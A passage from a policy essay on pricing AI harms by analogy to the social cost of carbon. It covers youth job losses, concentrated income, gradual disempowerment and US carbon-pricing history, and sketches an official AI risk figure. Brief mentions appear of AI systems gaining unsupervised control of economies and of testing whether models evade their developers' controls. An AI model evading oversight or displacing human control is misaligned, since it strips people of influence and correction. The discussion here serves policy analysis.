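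A government can use carbon tax revenue for compensation. Mintz-Woo gives the example of Ireland, which reserves the increase in its carbon tax revenue for people who struggle to pay for energy, workers who have to change jobs, and green infrastructure. Nobody can compensate the dead, so even gradual harm can be only partly compensated. Compensation for extinction would have to be paid before the event, and if the risk is more than fairly small, there may be no sum large enough.

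Insurance works when only a few customers suffer losses at the same time. If 3,000 households each face a 1-in-300 yearly chance of a $300,000 fire, about ten houses burn each year, and a premium of $1,000 per household covers the loss. A drought across a whole region is harder to insure against because it harms many customers at once. Insurance can't cover extinction, which would leave neither insurers nor customers.

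Economists have raised the SCC several times as evidence improved, and a government that charged too little in 2010 can charge more now. If the price on extinction risk from AI is too low, extinction may happen before anyone can correct it. This is a reason to lean towards a higher price, which can be lowered later. There is still a limit to how high it should go, because slowing AI could delay medical treatments, and the deaths of people waiting for them would also be irreversible.

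**Discounting and equity weights.** Discounting for growth is right only for people who share in that growth. *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty* points out that standard SCC estimates ignore the large sections of society that do not. Equity weights based on each group's own future income would correct this error, but neither discounting nor equity weighting reduces the loss of a whole life.

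### Young workers

Among AI's gradual harms, the best data are on lost work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the payrolls of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could take on. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three fifths.

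Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Employment fell where people used AI mainly to automate tasks, and stayed flat or rose where they used it mainly to help with their work.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it is premature to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones that people can do from home. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Junior hiring also began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, which supports their view.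 Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that both causes matter, because remote work broke junior jobs into routine pieces that AI could then take over.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the objection with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths narrowed only from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cut it to 9.1 points, and with all the controls it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Education may explain the gap instead of AI, or it may be part of how AI does the damage, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that formal courses teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

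Other evidence is just as divided. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in US graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14 per cent fall in full-time employment of 20-to-24-year-olds in exposed occupations since 2022, but that Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the Union.

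This dispute would directly affect the price. As an illustration, if each young person shut out of an exposed job earned $5,000 a year less for ten years, a 17.9-point effect would cost about $8 billion for every million young people in the most exposed occupations, at a 2 per cent discount rate. A 9.1-point effect would cost $4.1 billion, and the estimate with all the controls is consistent with no cost.

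The price would leave out part of those lost wages and add spillovers such as lost payroll tax. Faivre and Cen cite another spillover from Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that replaced workers buy less from other businesses and that the firm that replaced them ignores this loss. The rate would also have to depend on how customers use AI, because a flat charge per token would tax a use that helps a nurse as heavily as one that replaces a clerk.

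Even so, researchers could estimate an SCC-style price for lost work. They would need to link data on which firms use AI for which tasks to workers' earnings, taxes and benefits over a decade or more. They would also need a fair comparison group, which is hard to find because firms that adopt AI early differ from those that wait. Most of the data exists, but AI companies hold much of the information about use, governments hold the earnings records, and nobody has combined the two.

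The existing safety net may not cover this harm. Unemployment insurance in the United States generally requires a record of earnings, so it does little for someone who has never been hired.

### Concentrated income

An unweighted sum of gains and losses does not measure the concentration of income. If AI moves $1 billion from workers on the median income to owners with ten times that income, the loss and the gain cancel. With η at 1.4 and median income as the reference, the workers' loss counts as $1 billion and the owners' gain as $40 million, for a net cost of $960 million.

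Analysts could make this calculation from tax records if they could tell how much of the change AI had caused. A charge per unit of AI would still be poorly targeted, because two companies might sell the same number of tokens while one is owned by pension funds and the other by a single billionaire. Taxes on income, profits or wealth would address the concentration of wealth directly, whatever caused it. The weighted figure is less useful for setting a price per unit than for judging whether an AI policy worsens inequality.

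### Lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps through public payments or shares in companies, but have less and less say over what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. A damage function measured in income would count relative disempowerment as a gain, because output would keep rising.

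Compensation could make this harm worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income, it replaces their lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. A price on lost work that funded such payments could therefore make up for lost income while deepening citizens' dependence on the state.

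They propose several measures of the problem:

- the shares of national income that go to workers and to AI systems;
- the share of major company decisions that AI systems make;
- the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision;
- the share of widely read or watched material that people create.

Labour's share of US income has shown no long decline so far. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

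Even complete data on all four would not be enough to put a money value on influence. Someone might sell their vote for $1,000, knowing that a single vote almost never decides an election. If 200 million voters did the same, the $200 billion they received would be poor compensation for the end of democracy. The price each person accepts reflects the small effect of one vote, so adding up those prices understates the loss of all the votes together. It is better to track lost influence with published indicators and set limits on it than to price it.

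Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold as Kulveit and colleagues describe, because every feedback in their account makes the problem worse and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the past, people have organised against technologies, reinterpreted them and changed their course. Climate economists have already had to answer a similar objection. Carleton and colleagues' projection of heat deaths fell by two-thirds once they allowed for rising incomes and adaptation. An estimate of lost influence that leaves out resistance may likewise be too high.

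Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken, because those who refuse to use AI lose out to those who use it, and AI could help states predict and prevent protest. Jedlička's alternative is also worrying, since he expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

### When gradual harm ends in permanent loss

Gradual unequal harm and a single total loss can be successive stages of one process. Jedlička summarises a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly weaken society until it collapses for good. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same pattern, with small disruptions wearing down resilience until one event sets off a catastrophe.

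The closest equivalent to a single total loss in climate economics is a tipping point, such as thawing permafrost that releases more greenhouse gas. Dietz and colleagues combined published models of eight tipping points. Some, like permafrost thaw, progress steadily with warming, while others, like the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, may start in any year, with a probability that rises with temperature. Together, the eight raised the average SCC by 24.5 per cent, from $52 to about $65. Thawing permafrost and methane from the ocean floor accounted for most of the increase, and two of the eight slightly lowered the SCC.

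When Dietz and colleagues varied all the uncertain assumptions, the SCC rose by 43 per cent on average, but it at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs. They think their estimates are probably too low because the underlying studies leave out some tipping points, interactions and kinds of damage. In a 2022 reply to criticism from Keen and colleagues, Dietz and colleagues said that the figures were informative even as a probable lower bound.

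A point of no return could add more than a quarter to a price on AI harm. In this model, climate tipping points lower average consumption by about 1 per cent at 3 °C of warming, and people go on living, trading and adapting afterwards, whereas the harm from a permanent loss of human influence has no such built-in limit.

An analyst could price the mixed case by multiplying the increase in the probability of permanent loss by the value of that loss, then adding the gradual damage. For example, an AI service might do $1 billion of gradual damage and add a one-in-10-million chance of permanent disempowerment. If each one-in-a-million chance of extinction were priced at $82 billion, and disempowerment were a tenth as bad, the added risk would be priced at $820 million and would nearly double the total. Every number used to price that risk is a guess, including the tenth, which depends on how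 good life would be for people who had lost control of their future.

People can correct the first part from experience, but the second only while they still have the power to act on what they learn. A regulator that waited for labour's share of income to fall from 60 to 30 per cent before raising the charge would be seeking support from voters whose work, taxes and strikes already mattered much less to the state.

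## How the United States set, revised and withdrew an official carbon figure

Federal agencies used the SCC only in the cost-benefit analysis of rules, for example on cars, refrigerators or power plants. The US government has never charged it to emitters. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to do such an analysis for major rules, and later presidents kept the requirement. Congress never wrote an SCC into federal law, so each president since 2009 has been able to decide whether and how agencies count the harm from carbon emissions.

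### The ruling that cutting carbon is not worth zero

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued new fuel economy standards for light trucks. The agency put a dollar value on benefits such as saved fuel, but not on the avoided carbon dioxide emissions, because published estimates of their value varied so widely. Several states and public-interest groups sued.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the challengers in 2007 and revised its opinion in August 2008. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the judges held that NHTSA's rule was arbitrary, partly for its "failure to monetize the value of carbon emissions". They accepted that the value was hard to estimate, but said an agency could not treat it as zero by leaving it out.

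The judges did not specify a figure, so each agency chose its own. The Interagency Working Group's *Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2010) lists the results. One Transportation Department rule used $2 a tonne for damage in the United States and $33 for damage worldwide, and also tested $80. The Energy Department used a range of $0 to $20 for US damage. EPA published preliminary worldwide figures of $40 and $68, depending on the discount rate. All these figures are for a tonne emitted in 2007, in 2006 or 2007 dollars.

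The Obama administration set up the Interagency Working Group in 2009 to give every agency the same carbon values. The group started with interim values from published studies. The models' estimates averaged about $33 at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $5 at 5 per cent, and the group used the midpoint, $19, as its central value.

### The 2010 design

For its own estimates, the Working Group ran DICE, FUND and PAGE with the same inputs and gave each model equal weight. It used one probability distribution for climate sensitivity, five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, and three discount rates. It kept the modellers' own choices for everything else, including the damage functions. This gave 45 combinations, 15 at each discount rate, and the group averaged each set of 15 to produce three figures. It added a fourth, the 95th percentile at 3 per cent, to represent worse damage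 than expected.

| Value per tonne, in 2007 dollars | Emitted in 2010 | Emitted in 2020 | Emitted in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at 5% | $4.70 | $6.80 | $15.70 |
| Average at 3% (central) | $21.40 | $26.30 | $44.90 |
| Average at 2.5% | $35.10 | $41.70 | $65.00 |
| 95th percentile at 3% | $64.90 | $80.70 | $136.20 |

The values rise over time because a tonne emitted later enters a warmer world with a larger economy to damage. An agency using the table multiplied the tonnes that a rule would prevent each year by that year's value, then discounted the results to the present. Preventing 10 million tonnes in 2020 would have a benefit in that year of $263 million at the central value, $68 million at the lowest and $807 million at the highest.

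The Interagency Working Group limited its figures to rules with a small effect on global emissions, and declined to say whether a social cost of carbon suits rules with larger effects. It called the estimates provisional and aimed to revisit them within two years.

The Interagency Working Group first revised its 2010 estimates a little over three years later. Its *Technical Update of the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2013) kept the scenarios, climate sensitivity and discount rates but used newer versions of the three models. The central value for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 rose from $26 to $43 in 2007 dollars, and small corrections brought it to $42 by 2016. In August 2016 the group extended the method to methane and nitrous oxide.

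### What the National Academies recommended in 2017

The Working Group asked the National Academies how to make later updates. Their report appeared in January 2017, days before Donald Trump took office. Its main recommendation was to stop averaging three complete models and build one framework out of four separate modules:

- a socioeconomic module, which projects population, income and emissions, with probabilities;
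- a climate module, which turns emissions into warming and sea-level rise;
- a damages module, which turns those changes into money;
- a discounting module, which converts each year's damage to a present value.

DICE, FUND and PAGE each had their own version of every step, so when their results differed, an official could not easily tell whether the difference came from how they modeled the carbon cycle or how they modeled crop losses.

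The committee set three criteria. The science in each module should match current peer-reviewed research. Analysts should quantify the main uncertainties where they can and list any they can't quantify. They should also explain each choice, say whether it rests on evidence or judgement, and publish the code so that other researchers can run and change it.

The committee faulted the Working Group for using constant discount rates with no link to economic growth. A future in which incomes stagnated got the same 3 per cent rate as one in which they boomed, whereas under the Ramsey rule the poorer future should have a lower rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) notes that the committee also thought the government's general guidance on cost-benefit analysis, from 2003, dealt poorly with long periods and uncertain rates.

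The committee wanted an update about every five years, with public comment and outside scientific review. A fixed timetable would have made it harder for an administration to revise the figure only when it wanted a different number, but nothing obliged a new president to follow the timetable.

### Counting only American damage

In March 2017 Trump disbanded the Working Group and withdrew its estimates. He told agencies to follow the 2003 guidance, which recommended discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent and a focus on effects within the United States. EPA then produced new figures from similar models. DICE treats the world as one economy, so EPA had to assume what share of the damage it projects would fall on Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the estimates in a 2019 rule on power plants were $1 a tonne at 7 per cent and $8 at 3 per cent, in 2016 dollars. Other accounts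 give a range of $1 to $7, probably because they refer to an earlier year of emissions.

People who favour a domestic figure argue that US rules impose costs on Americans and should be judged by what Americans gain. They also doubt that other countries will reciprocate if the United States counts damage to them. Supporters of a worldwide figure reply that damage abroad also affects Americans, for example through trade, and that American emissions cuts encourage other countries to cut theirs.

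That encouragement could be worth a lot. Suppose each tonne emitted anywhere does $7 of damage to Americans. The United States emits roughly one-eighth of the world's total, so if every other country matched its cuts in proportion, each tonne it cut would lead to roughly seven tonnes of cuts abroad. The United States would then gain 8 × $7, or $56, for each tonne it cut, which is more than the Working Group's worldwide value of about $48 in the same 2016 dollars. With no matching, it would gain $7. A country that cared only about itself could therefore defend any figure between $7 and $56, depending on how it expected others to respond.

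Courts have tended to accept the worldwide figure. In 2016 an appeals court upheld the Energy Department's use of it in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of a methane rule, partly because the government had counted only domestic damage.

Joe Biden re-established the Working Group on his first day in office in January 2021. In February, the Interagency Working Group's *Social Cost of Carbon, Methane, and Nitrous Oxide* (2021) restored the 2016 estimates, adjusted for inflation. The central value was $51 for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars, with alternatives of $14, $76 and $152. The group was due to replace these interim values in early 2022 but never published a final set. Louisiana and other states sued to stop agencies using the interim figures. A judge sided with them in February 2022, but an appeals court suspended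 his order the next month and later dismissed the case because the states had not shown that the figures harmed them. No court decided whether a president may set an SCC without Congress.

### How EPA carried out the recommendations

EPA went ahead without the group, publishing a draft in 2022 and the final estimates in November 2023 as supporting material for a rule on methane from oil and gas. In 2020 dollars, the estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020 were $120 at a near-term discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 at 2 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. For a tonne emitted in 2030, they ranged from $140 to $380.

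The report follows the Academies' four steps. Population, income and emissions come from the same probabilistic projections as in GIVE. A small climate model, which researchers had checked against much larger ones, calculates the warming. EPA's code, *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, gives equal weight to three damage modules: the Climate Impact Lab's, GIVE's and a synthesis of published studies.

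The discount rate now depends on growth. In the central case, EPA sets the pure rate of time preference at 0.2 per cent and η at 1.24, so that

$$r_t = 0.2\% + 1.24\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is growth in consumption per person. If growth averages 1 per cent over a century, the rate is 1.44 per cent, and $1 million of damage at the end of it is worth $239,000 today. If growth averages 2 per cent, the rate is 2.68 per cent and the damage is worth $71,000.

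EPA also took the draft through public comment and outside review, and put the code and a workbook online with the final report. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called the report a "huge advance" and judged that it had adopted all of the Academies' short-term recommendations and some of the longer-term ones. In its comment *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the Washington research institute Resources for the Future described the draft as the best available science. Both opinions are informed but not detached, because Cropper had co-chaired the Academies' committee and researchers at the institute had led the work on GIVE.

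The new method still required some judgement. EPA averaged rival damage estimates with equal weights, for example, because no one had shown which was the most accurate. The Academies' timetable for updates was still only a recommendation.

### How much came from science, discounting and geography

EPA's central figure is 3.7 times the interim $51. *The social cost of greenhouse gas emissions is about to get much more expensive*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, attributes the rise to a lower discount rate and better science without dividing it between them. A rough split is possible because both sets of official figures include an estimate at a 2.5 per cent discount rate. That estimate rose from $76 to $120, so new data and methods raised the figure by a factor of about 1.6. The change in the central rate from 3 to 2 per cent accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4.

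At a 3 per cent discount rate, the Working Group's central value for worldwide damage, in 2016 dollars, was about $48 for a tonne emitted in 2020 and $57 for one emitted in 2030. At the same rate, the domestic figures, which counted only American damage, were $7 or $8.

| When | What changed | Effect on the figure, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Newer versions of the three models | Multiplied by 1.6 |
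| 2017 | Only damage in the United States | Divided by 6 or 7 |
| 2017 | Discount rate of 7% instead of 3% | Divided by about 8 |
| 2021 | Return to worldwide damage and 3% | Back to the 2016 value |
| 2023 | New data, models and discounting method | Multiplied by 1.6 |
| 2023 | Near-term rate of 2% instead of 3% | Multiplied by 2.4 |

Thirteen years of research multiplied the figure by about 2.6, while the choices of whose damage to count and whether to discount at 3 or 7 per cent changed it by a factor of about 50. Some evidence supported the lower discount rate of 2023, since the 2003 guidance had based its 3 per cent rate on the return on government debt, which fell over the next two decades.

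### The withdrawal of 2025

Trump disbanded the Working Group again on 20 January 2025, in Executive Order 14154, and withdrew everything it had published. The order criticises the SCC for "logical deficiencies", weak science, politicisation and lack of a basis in legislation. It gave EPA 60 days to issue guidance and to consider removing the calculation from all federal permits and rules. Lee Zeldin, the head of EPA, then announced a review of the figure, which he said had imposed major costs.

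The guidance came out on 5 May 2025 as memorandum M-25-27, from Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, tells agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. He expects the cases that need a money value to be "few to none". Even an agency that has to count tonnes should not convert them into dollars, because the uncertainties are too great. He names eight:

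- whether, and how far, human emissions are changing the climate;
- how changes in climate affect the environment and the economy;
- how the climate and the economy interact;
- future economic growth in every country;
- future world population;
- technology that may cut emissions or help people adapt;
- the effect of emissions on the US firms that the rules cover;
- the choice of discount rate.

Most of these uncertainties are real, though scientists have settled whether human emissions warm the planet. EPA's 2023 method gave probabilities to future growth and population and reported results at three discount rates. Clark objects that any dollar figure would mislead the public, because people would weigh it against more concrete costs. But growth, technology and discount rates also affect what a rule will cost industry over twenty years, and the memorandum does not stop agencies from estimating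 that cost in dollars.

Clark also had to address the 2008 ruling. He writes that no Supreme Court decision known to his office requires agencies to monetise emissions. If an appeals court has required it, he says, an agency should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the government's practice of not following an appeals court's reading of the law in other cases.

### From the figure to the rules themselves

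In January 2026 EPA extended the argument to ordinary air pollution. In a rule on gas turbines, it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for other methods, because it said such values suggested more certainty than it had. It still estimated that the rule would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. The New York Times wrote that EPA had valued human life at "Zero Dollars". A commentary on Mondaq (2026) calls that reaction more political than legal, because the Clean Air Act does not require EPA to weigh costs against monetised health benefits when it sets limits of this kind. That is a fair point about the law, but cost-benefit analysis still informs the public and the White House officials who review each rule.

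On 12 February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from vehicles, and EPA repealed those limits at the same time. The National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) sets out EPA's two main grounds. The agency says the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicles in order to address global climate change, and that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate through 2100.

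That second argument is the reverse of the reasoning behind an SCC. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, cite an estimate that the Biden-era vehicle standards and related policies would have avoided nearly 8 billion tonnes of emissions over three decades. At 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, that is about 0.004 °C of warming, which is too little to measure. At $51 a tonne, avoiding those emissions is worth about $400 billion, because a tiny change in temperature affects everybody for a very long time. EPA might answer that the legal test under the Act is whether vehicles contribute to a danger, not how much the harm is worth in dollars.

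On 14 September 2026, EPA announced the repeal of most of its 2024 carbon limits for coal and gas plants, effective 16 November. The repeal rests mainly on cost and on doubts about carbon-capture technology, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). In a separate proposal, open for comment until 2 November, EPA makes the broader claim that it has no authority over power plants' greenhouse gases. It expects to finish that proposal in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026).

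By early October 2026, the courts had not decided the main questions. Environmental and health groups had sued over the power plant repeal within days (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*), and 21 states followed (Sorg, 2026, *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*).

*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), published on the blog Watts Up With That?, which is hostile to climate regulation, reports that the case on the endangerment finding was moving slowly, and that in mid-August the appeals court in Washington still had no timetable for the main written arguments. Some of the delay came from the challengers. Menton, who supports the repeal, describes a motion they filed on 29 July to pause the case for 30 days. They complained that, between the draft and the final rule, EPA had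 replaced the modelling behind its claim of no material effect, using methods and data the public had never seen. The Academies' transparency criterion was meant to prevent the same fault in an SCC.

In a separate case, Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for climate damage, and the Supreme Court scheduled arguments for 5 October. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that the Justice Department sides with the companies because it considers EPA, not the states, the main regulator of greenhouse gas emissions. That argument is in tension with EPA's own position that the Clean Air Act gives it no such role.

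### Does leaving the figure out set it at zero?

Critics of the SCC have two good arguments. The first is that Congress never approved the figure, although it can affect rules worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The second is that officials have so much freedom in choosing the inputs that the figure can change with election results, which Issues in Science and Technology reports is cynically called "policy-based evidence-making". Within six years, published values for roughly the same tonne ranged from $1 to $190, and both administrations could cite published models.

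Defenders answer that leaving the figure out of an analysis also chooses a number, zero, which is the one least likely to be right. The judges reasoned the same way in 2008. A supporter of Clark's approach could reply that listing tonnes without a price doesn't value them at zero, since officials can read the list and use their judgement. In practice, it is hard to weigh a list of tonnes against a dollar total.

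The power plant repeal shows that a decision can depend on the SCC, and that an agency can avoid defending a figure by not publishing one. EPA says the repeal will save $310 billion. KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants* reports that in 2024 EPA expected the same limits to produce $120 billion in health benefits through 2047. EPA also projected that they would prevent 1.38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Subtracting the health benefits from the savings leaves $190 billion, or about $138 for each tonne prevented. On these numbers, the limits would be worth keeping at EPA's SCC of $190 a tonne, but not at $51 or $8. The calculation is rough, because the savings and the benefits come from different administrations, which may have used different years and discount rates.

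Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz found that few of the Obama administration's decisions seemed to depend on the SCC, even for rules aimed at carbon dioxide, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The low figures of Trump's first term had more effect, since the Congressional Research Service says they played a role in several decisions to repeal or weaken earlier rules.

### Who still uses one

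States do not need federal permission to use an SCC in their own planning. New York and Colorado have laws that direct state regulators to use one. WVTF's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026) reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia put a figure of $262 a tonne in her October 2026 energy plan. EPA's $190, adjusted for inflation and for a tonne emitted in 2026, comes to about the same amount, so the plan probably relies on the estimate that the federal government has abandoned. Steve Haner of the Jefferson Forum told WVTF that the number was made up to sell wind and solar power. Tim Cywinski of the Sierra Club was willing to argue about its size, but said that planning without any figure was "flying blind".

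In 2023, Canada adopted values based on EPA's draft, with a figure of C$261 (in 2021 Canadian dollars) for a tonne emitted that year. Germany's environment agency recommends two figures for a tonne emitted in 2024: €300 with a pure rate of time preference of 1 per cent, and €880 with a rate of zero. Publishing both makes the choice about future generations visible, but an official who needs a single number still has to make that choice.

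## How an official AI risk figure could be produced

An agency that had to produce an official figure for AI risk could follow the American procedure for carbon. It would get legal authority, decide what the figure is for, build it from separate modules, publish the ranges and code, invite outside review and update the figure on a timetable. Some of these steps would be fairly easy to apply to AI. Estimating the hazard would be harder, so the agency would also need a method that works without a credible probability.

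### Authority and purpose

Because the SCC rested on executive action alone, a new president could withdraw it in a day. A statute would be harder to undo. Congress could name an agency to set the figure, and specify which decisions must use it and when it must be updated.

Any costly federal rule based on the figure would have to comply with the deregulation order of January 2025. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) tells agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each significant new rule and to offset its costs in full. An AI rule that cost companies $10 billion a year would need $10 billion a year in savings elsewhere, and even a rule that Congress requires generally needs offsets later. National security rules are exempt, but binding ones are exempt only if they also qualify for the legal exception that lets agencies skip public notice and comment.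 An agency that used the exemption might therefore lose the open review that makes a risk figure credible.

The order limits costs, but Clark confirms that agencies must still weigh benefits when they decide on a rule. Agencies would use an official figure in that weighing. An official choosing between safety measures needs to know only the value of a small cut in risk, while a tax office also needs to know how much risk each training run adds.

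*Circular A-4* (2023), the Biden administration's guidance on cost-benefit analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), encourages agencies to share a valuation when many rules produce the same outcome. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is the same outcome whichever rule achieves it, so agencies could share a value for it. If they counted only Americans, that value would be the $3.4 billion calculated earlier. Like the SCC, it would need a stated limit on the size of the risk changes it covers.

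### The four modules

| Module | Existing evidence | Who could supply it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development scenarios | Trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores | Epoch AI, forecasting panels, developers | Data on how developers use models internally |
| Hazard | Tests of dangerous abilities and of whether models evade controls | National AI institutes, independent auditors | Any observed link between test results and extinction |
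| Consequences | Records of cyberattacks, pandemics and lost work | Security, health and labour agencies | The chance that a catastrophe kills everyone |
| Valuation and discounting | VSL studies and surveys on discounting | Economists inside and outside government | Agreement on how to count foreigners and future people |

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test advanced models and could run the same tests on each new generation. The International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, could give the modules a common scientific basis, much as the IPCC's assessments do for climate models. The report does not give a probability of extinction, so the agency would have to get one from forecasting panels.

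OMB allows agencies to present separate scenarios when scientific uncertainty is too great to assign probabilities. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and would cut yearly extinction risk by 1 in a million if AI progress is slow, and by 20 in a million if it is fast. The benefit is $3.4 billion in the slow case and $68 billion in the fast one. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the fast case has more than about a 10 per cent chance of happening. Officials would still have to judge whether the chance is that high, but that is a narrower question than how likely extinction is.

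The consequences module should leave some effects unpriced. OMB warns that people's individual choices cannot fully measure the value of civil rights, liberties or human dignity, and tells agencies to put important unpriced effects in a prominent summary table. The agency could list lost influence there and state how large the loss would likely be, who would suffer it and whether they could regain their influence.

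The agency would do better to publish several valuations than a single figure that hides the choice between them. For example, it could publish both the $3.4 billion for American deaths and the $82 billion for deaths worldwide. OMB also accepts the chance of a catastrophe as a reason to discount distant benefits, but for an AI rule the agency would have to model that chance separately.

Publishing the code would let outsiders change these choices and rerun the calculation. Some inputs could not be published, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon might help someone build it. Reviewers with security clearance could check that material and publish their judgement of it. The review panel would also need members with no financial ties to AI developers, who may be hard to find because companies employ so many of the field's specialists.

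The Academies' five-year interval for updating the SCC would be far too long for an AI risk figure. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 180 in five years, and an estimate of the hazard per operation could go out of date just as fast. The agency could update the scenarios and the hazard estimate every six months and the valuation every few years.

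Frequent updates create a problem because a federal rule often takes more than a year to finish. OMB had a solution for its discount rate, which it planned to revise every three years. An agency could finish a rule using the rate in force when it proposed the rule, unless OMB had updated the rate more than once since then. If the AI risk figure were updated every six months, it would change more than once before most AI rules were finished, so agencies would need a longer grace period.

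### Structured expert elicitation

Expert elicitation is a formal way of turning specialists' judgement into probabilities. The agency chooses experts with different views, gives them the same evidence and asks them about exactly defined quantities. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range, for instance one with a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below it and a 5 per cent chance that it is above. In the Delphi method, the experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Other methods keep the experts apart so that a confident speaker cannot sway the rest.

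The agency scores the experts by mixing in test questions whose answers it knows or will soon learn. The best-known version of this method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, rewards experts first for ranges that contain the true value as often as they claim, and then for ranges narrow enough to be useful. Suppose two experts each give 90 per cent ranges for ten quantities, and the first expert's ranges contain nine of the true values while the second's contain five. Someone whose ranges were really 90 per cent reliable would do that badly only about once in 600 tries, so the second expert would get almost no weight.

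AI forecasters have sometimes failed this kind of test. Shulman and Thornley cite a group that gave 90 per cent ranges in August 2021 for AI scores on four benchmarks. By June 2022, two scores lay outside their ranges. If the benchmarks were independent, a well-calibrated group would miss that many only about 5 per cent of the time.

The agency then combines the answers, usually by a weighted average. The choice of experts can affect the result far more than the weights they are given. If one expert puts a yearly risk at 100 in a million and another at 1 in a million, equal weights give 50.5 in a million. Giving the first expert 70 per cent of the weight raises the result to 70.3, and giving the second 70 per cent lowers it to 30.7. Leaving the first expert off the panel lowers it to 1.

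EPA used elicitation in 2006 when it tightened its standard for fine particles, the tiny specks of soot and other pollutants that people breathe in. It asked 12 leading researchers how much a small cut in the particles would reduce deaths, and reported the results for each expert separately. The yearly benefits ranged from about $9 billion to $76 billion depending on the expert, so even the lowest estimate exceeded the costs of about $5.4 billion.

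Those experts were interpreting long studies of deaths in polluted cities, and no similar studies exist for extinction. An AI panel would do better with questions about the effects of a particular rule, such as how many of the models that evade their developers' controls a compulsory test would catch. Later tests could check the answers to those questions, but not estimates of extinction risk.

### Break-even analysis

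When nobody can supply a credible probability, an agency can use break-even analysis, which finds the smallest benefit that would justify a rule's cost. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which the Trump administration reinstated in 2025, tells agencies to use this method when benefits they cannot quantify are likely to be important. OMB made the method optional in 2023 but added guidance on catastrophes. Under that guidance, an agency that could estimate the damage from a catastrophe, but not how much a rule would change its probability, could calculate how large the change would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile. The 2003 text does not mention this use, but it fits the general instruction.

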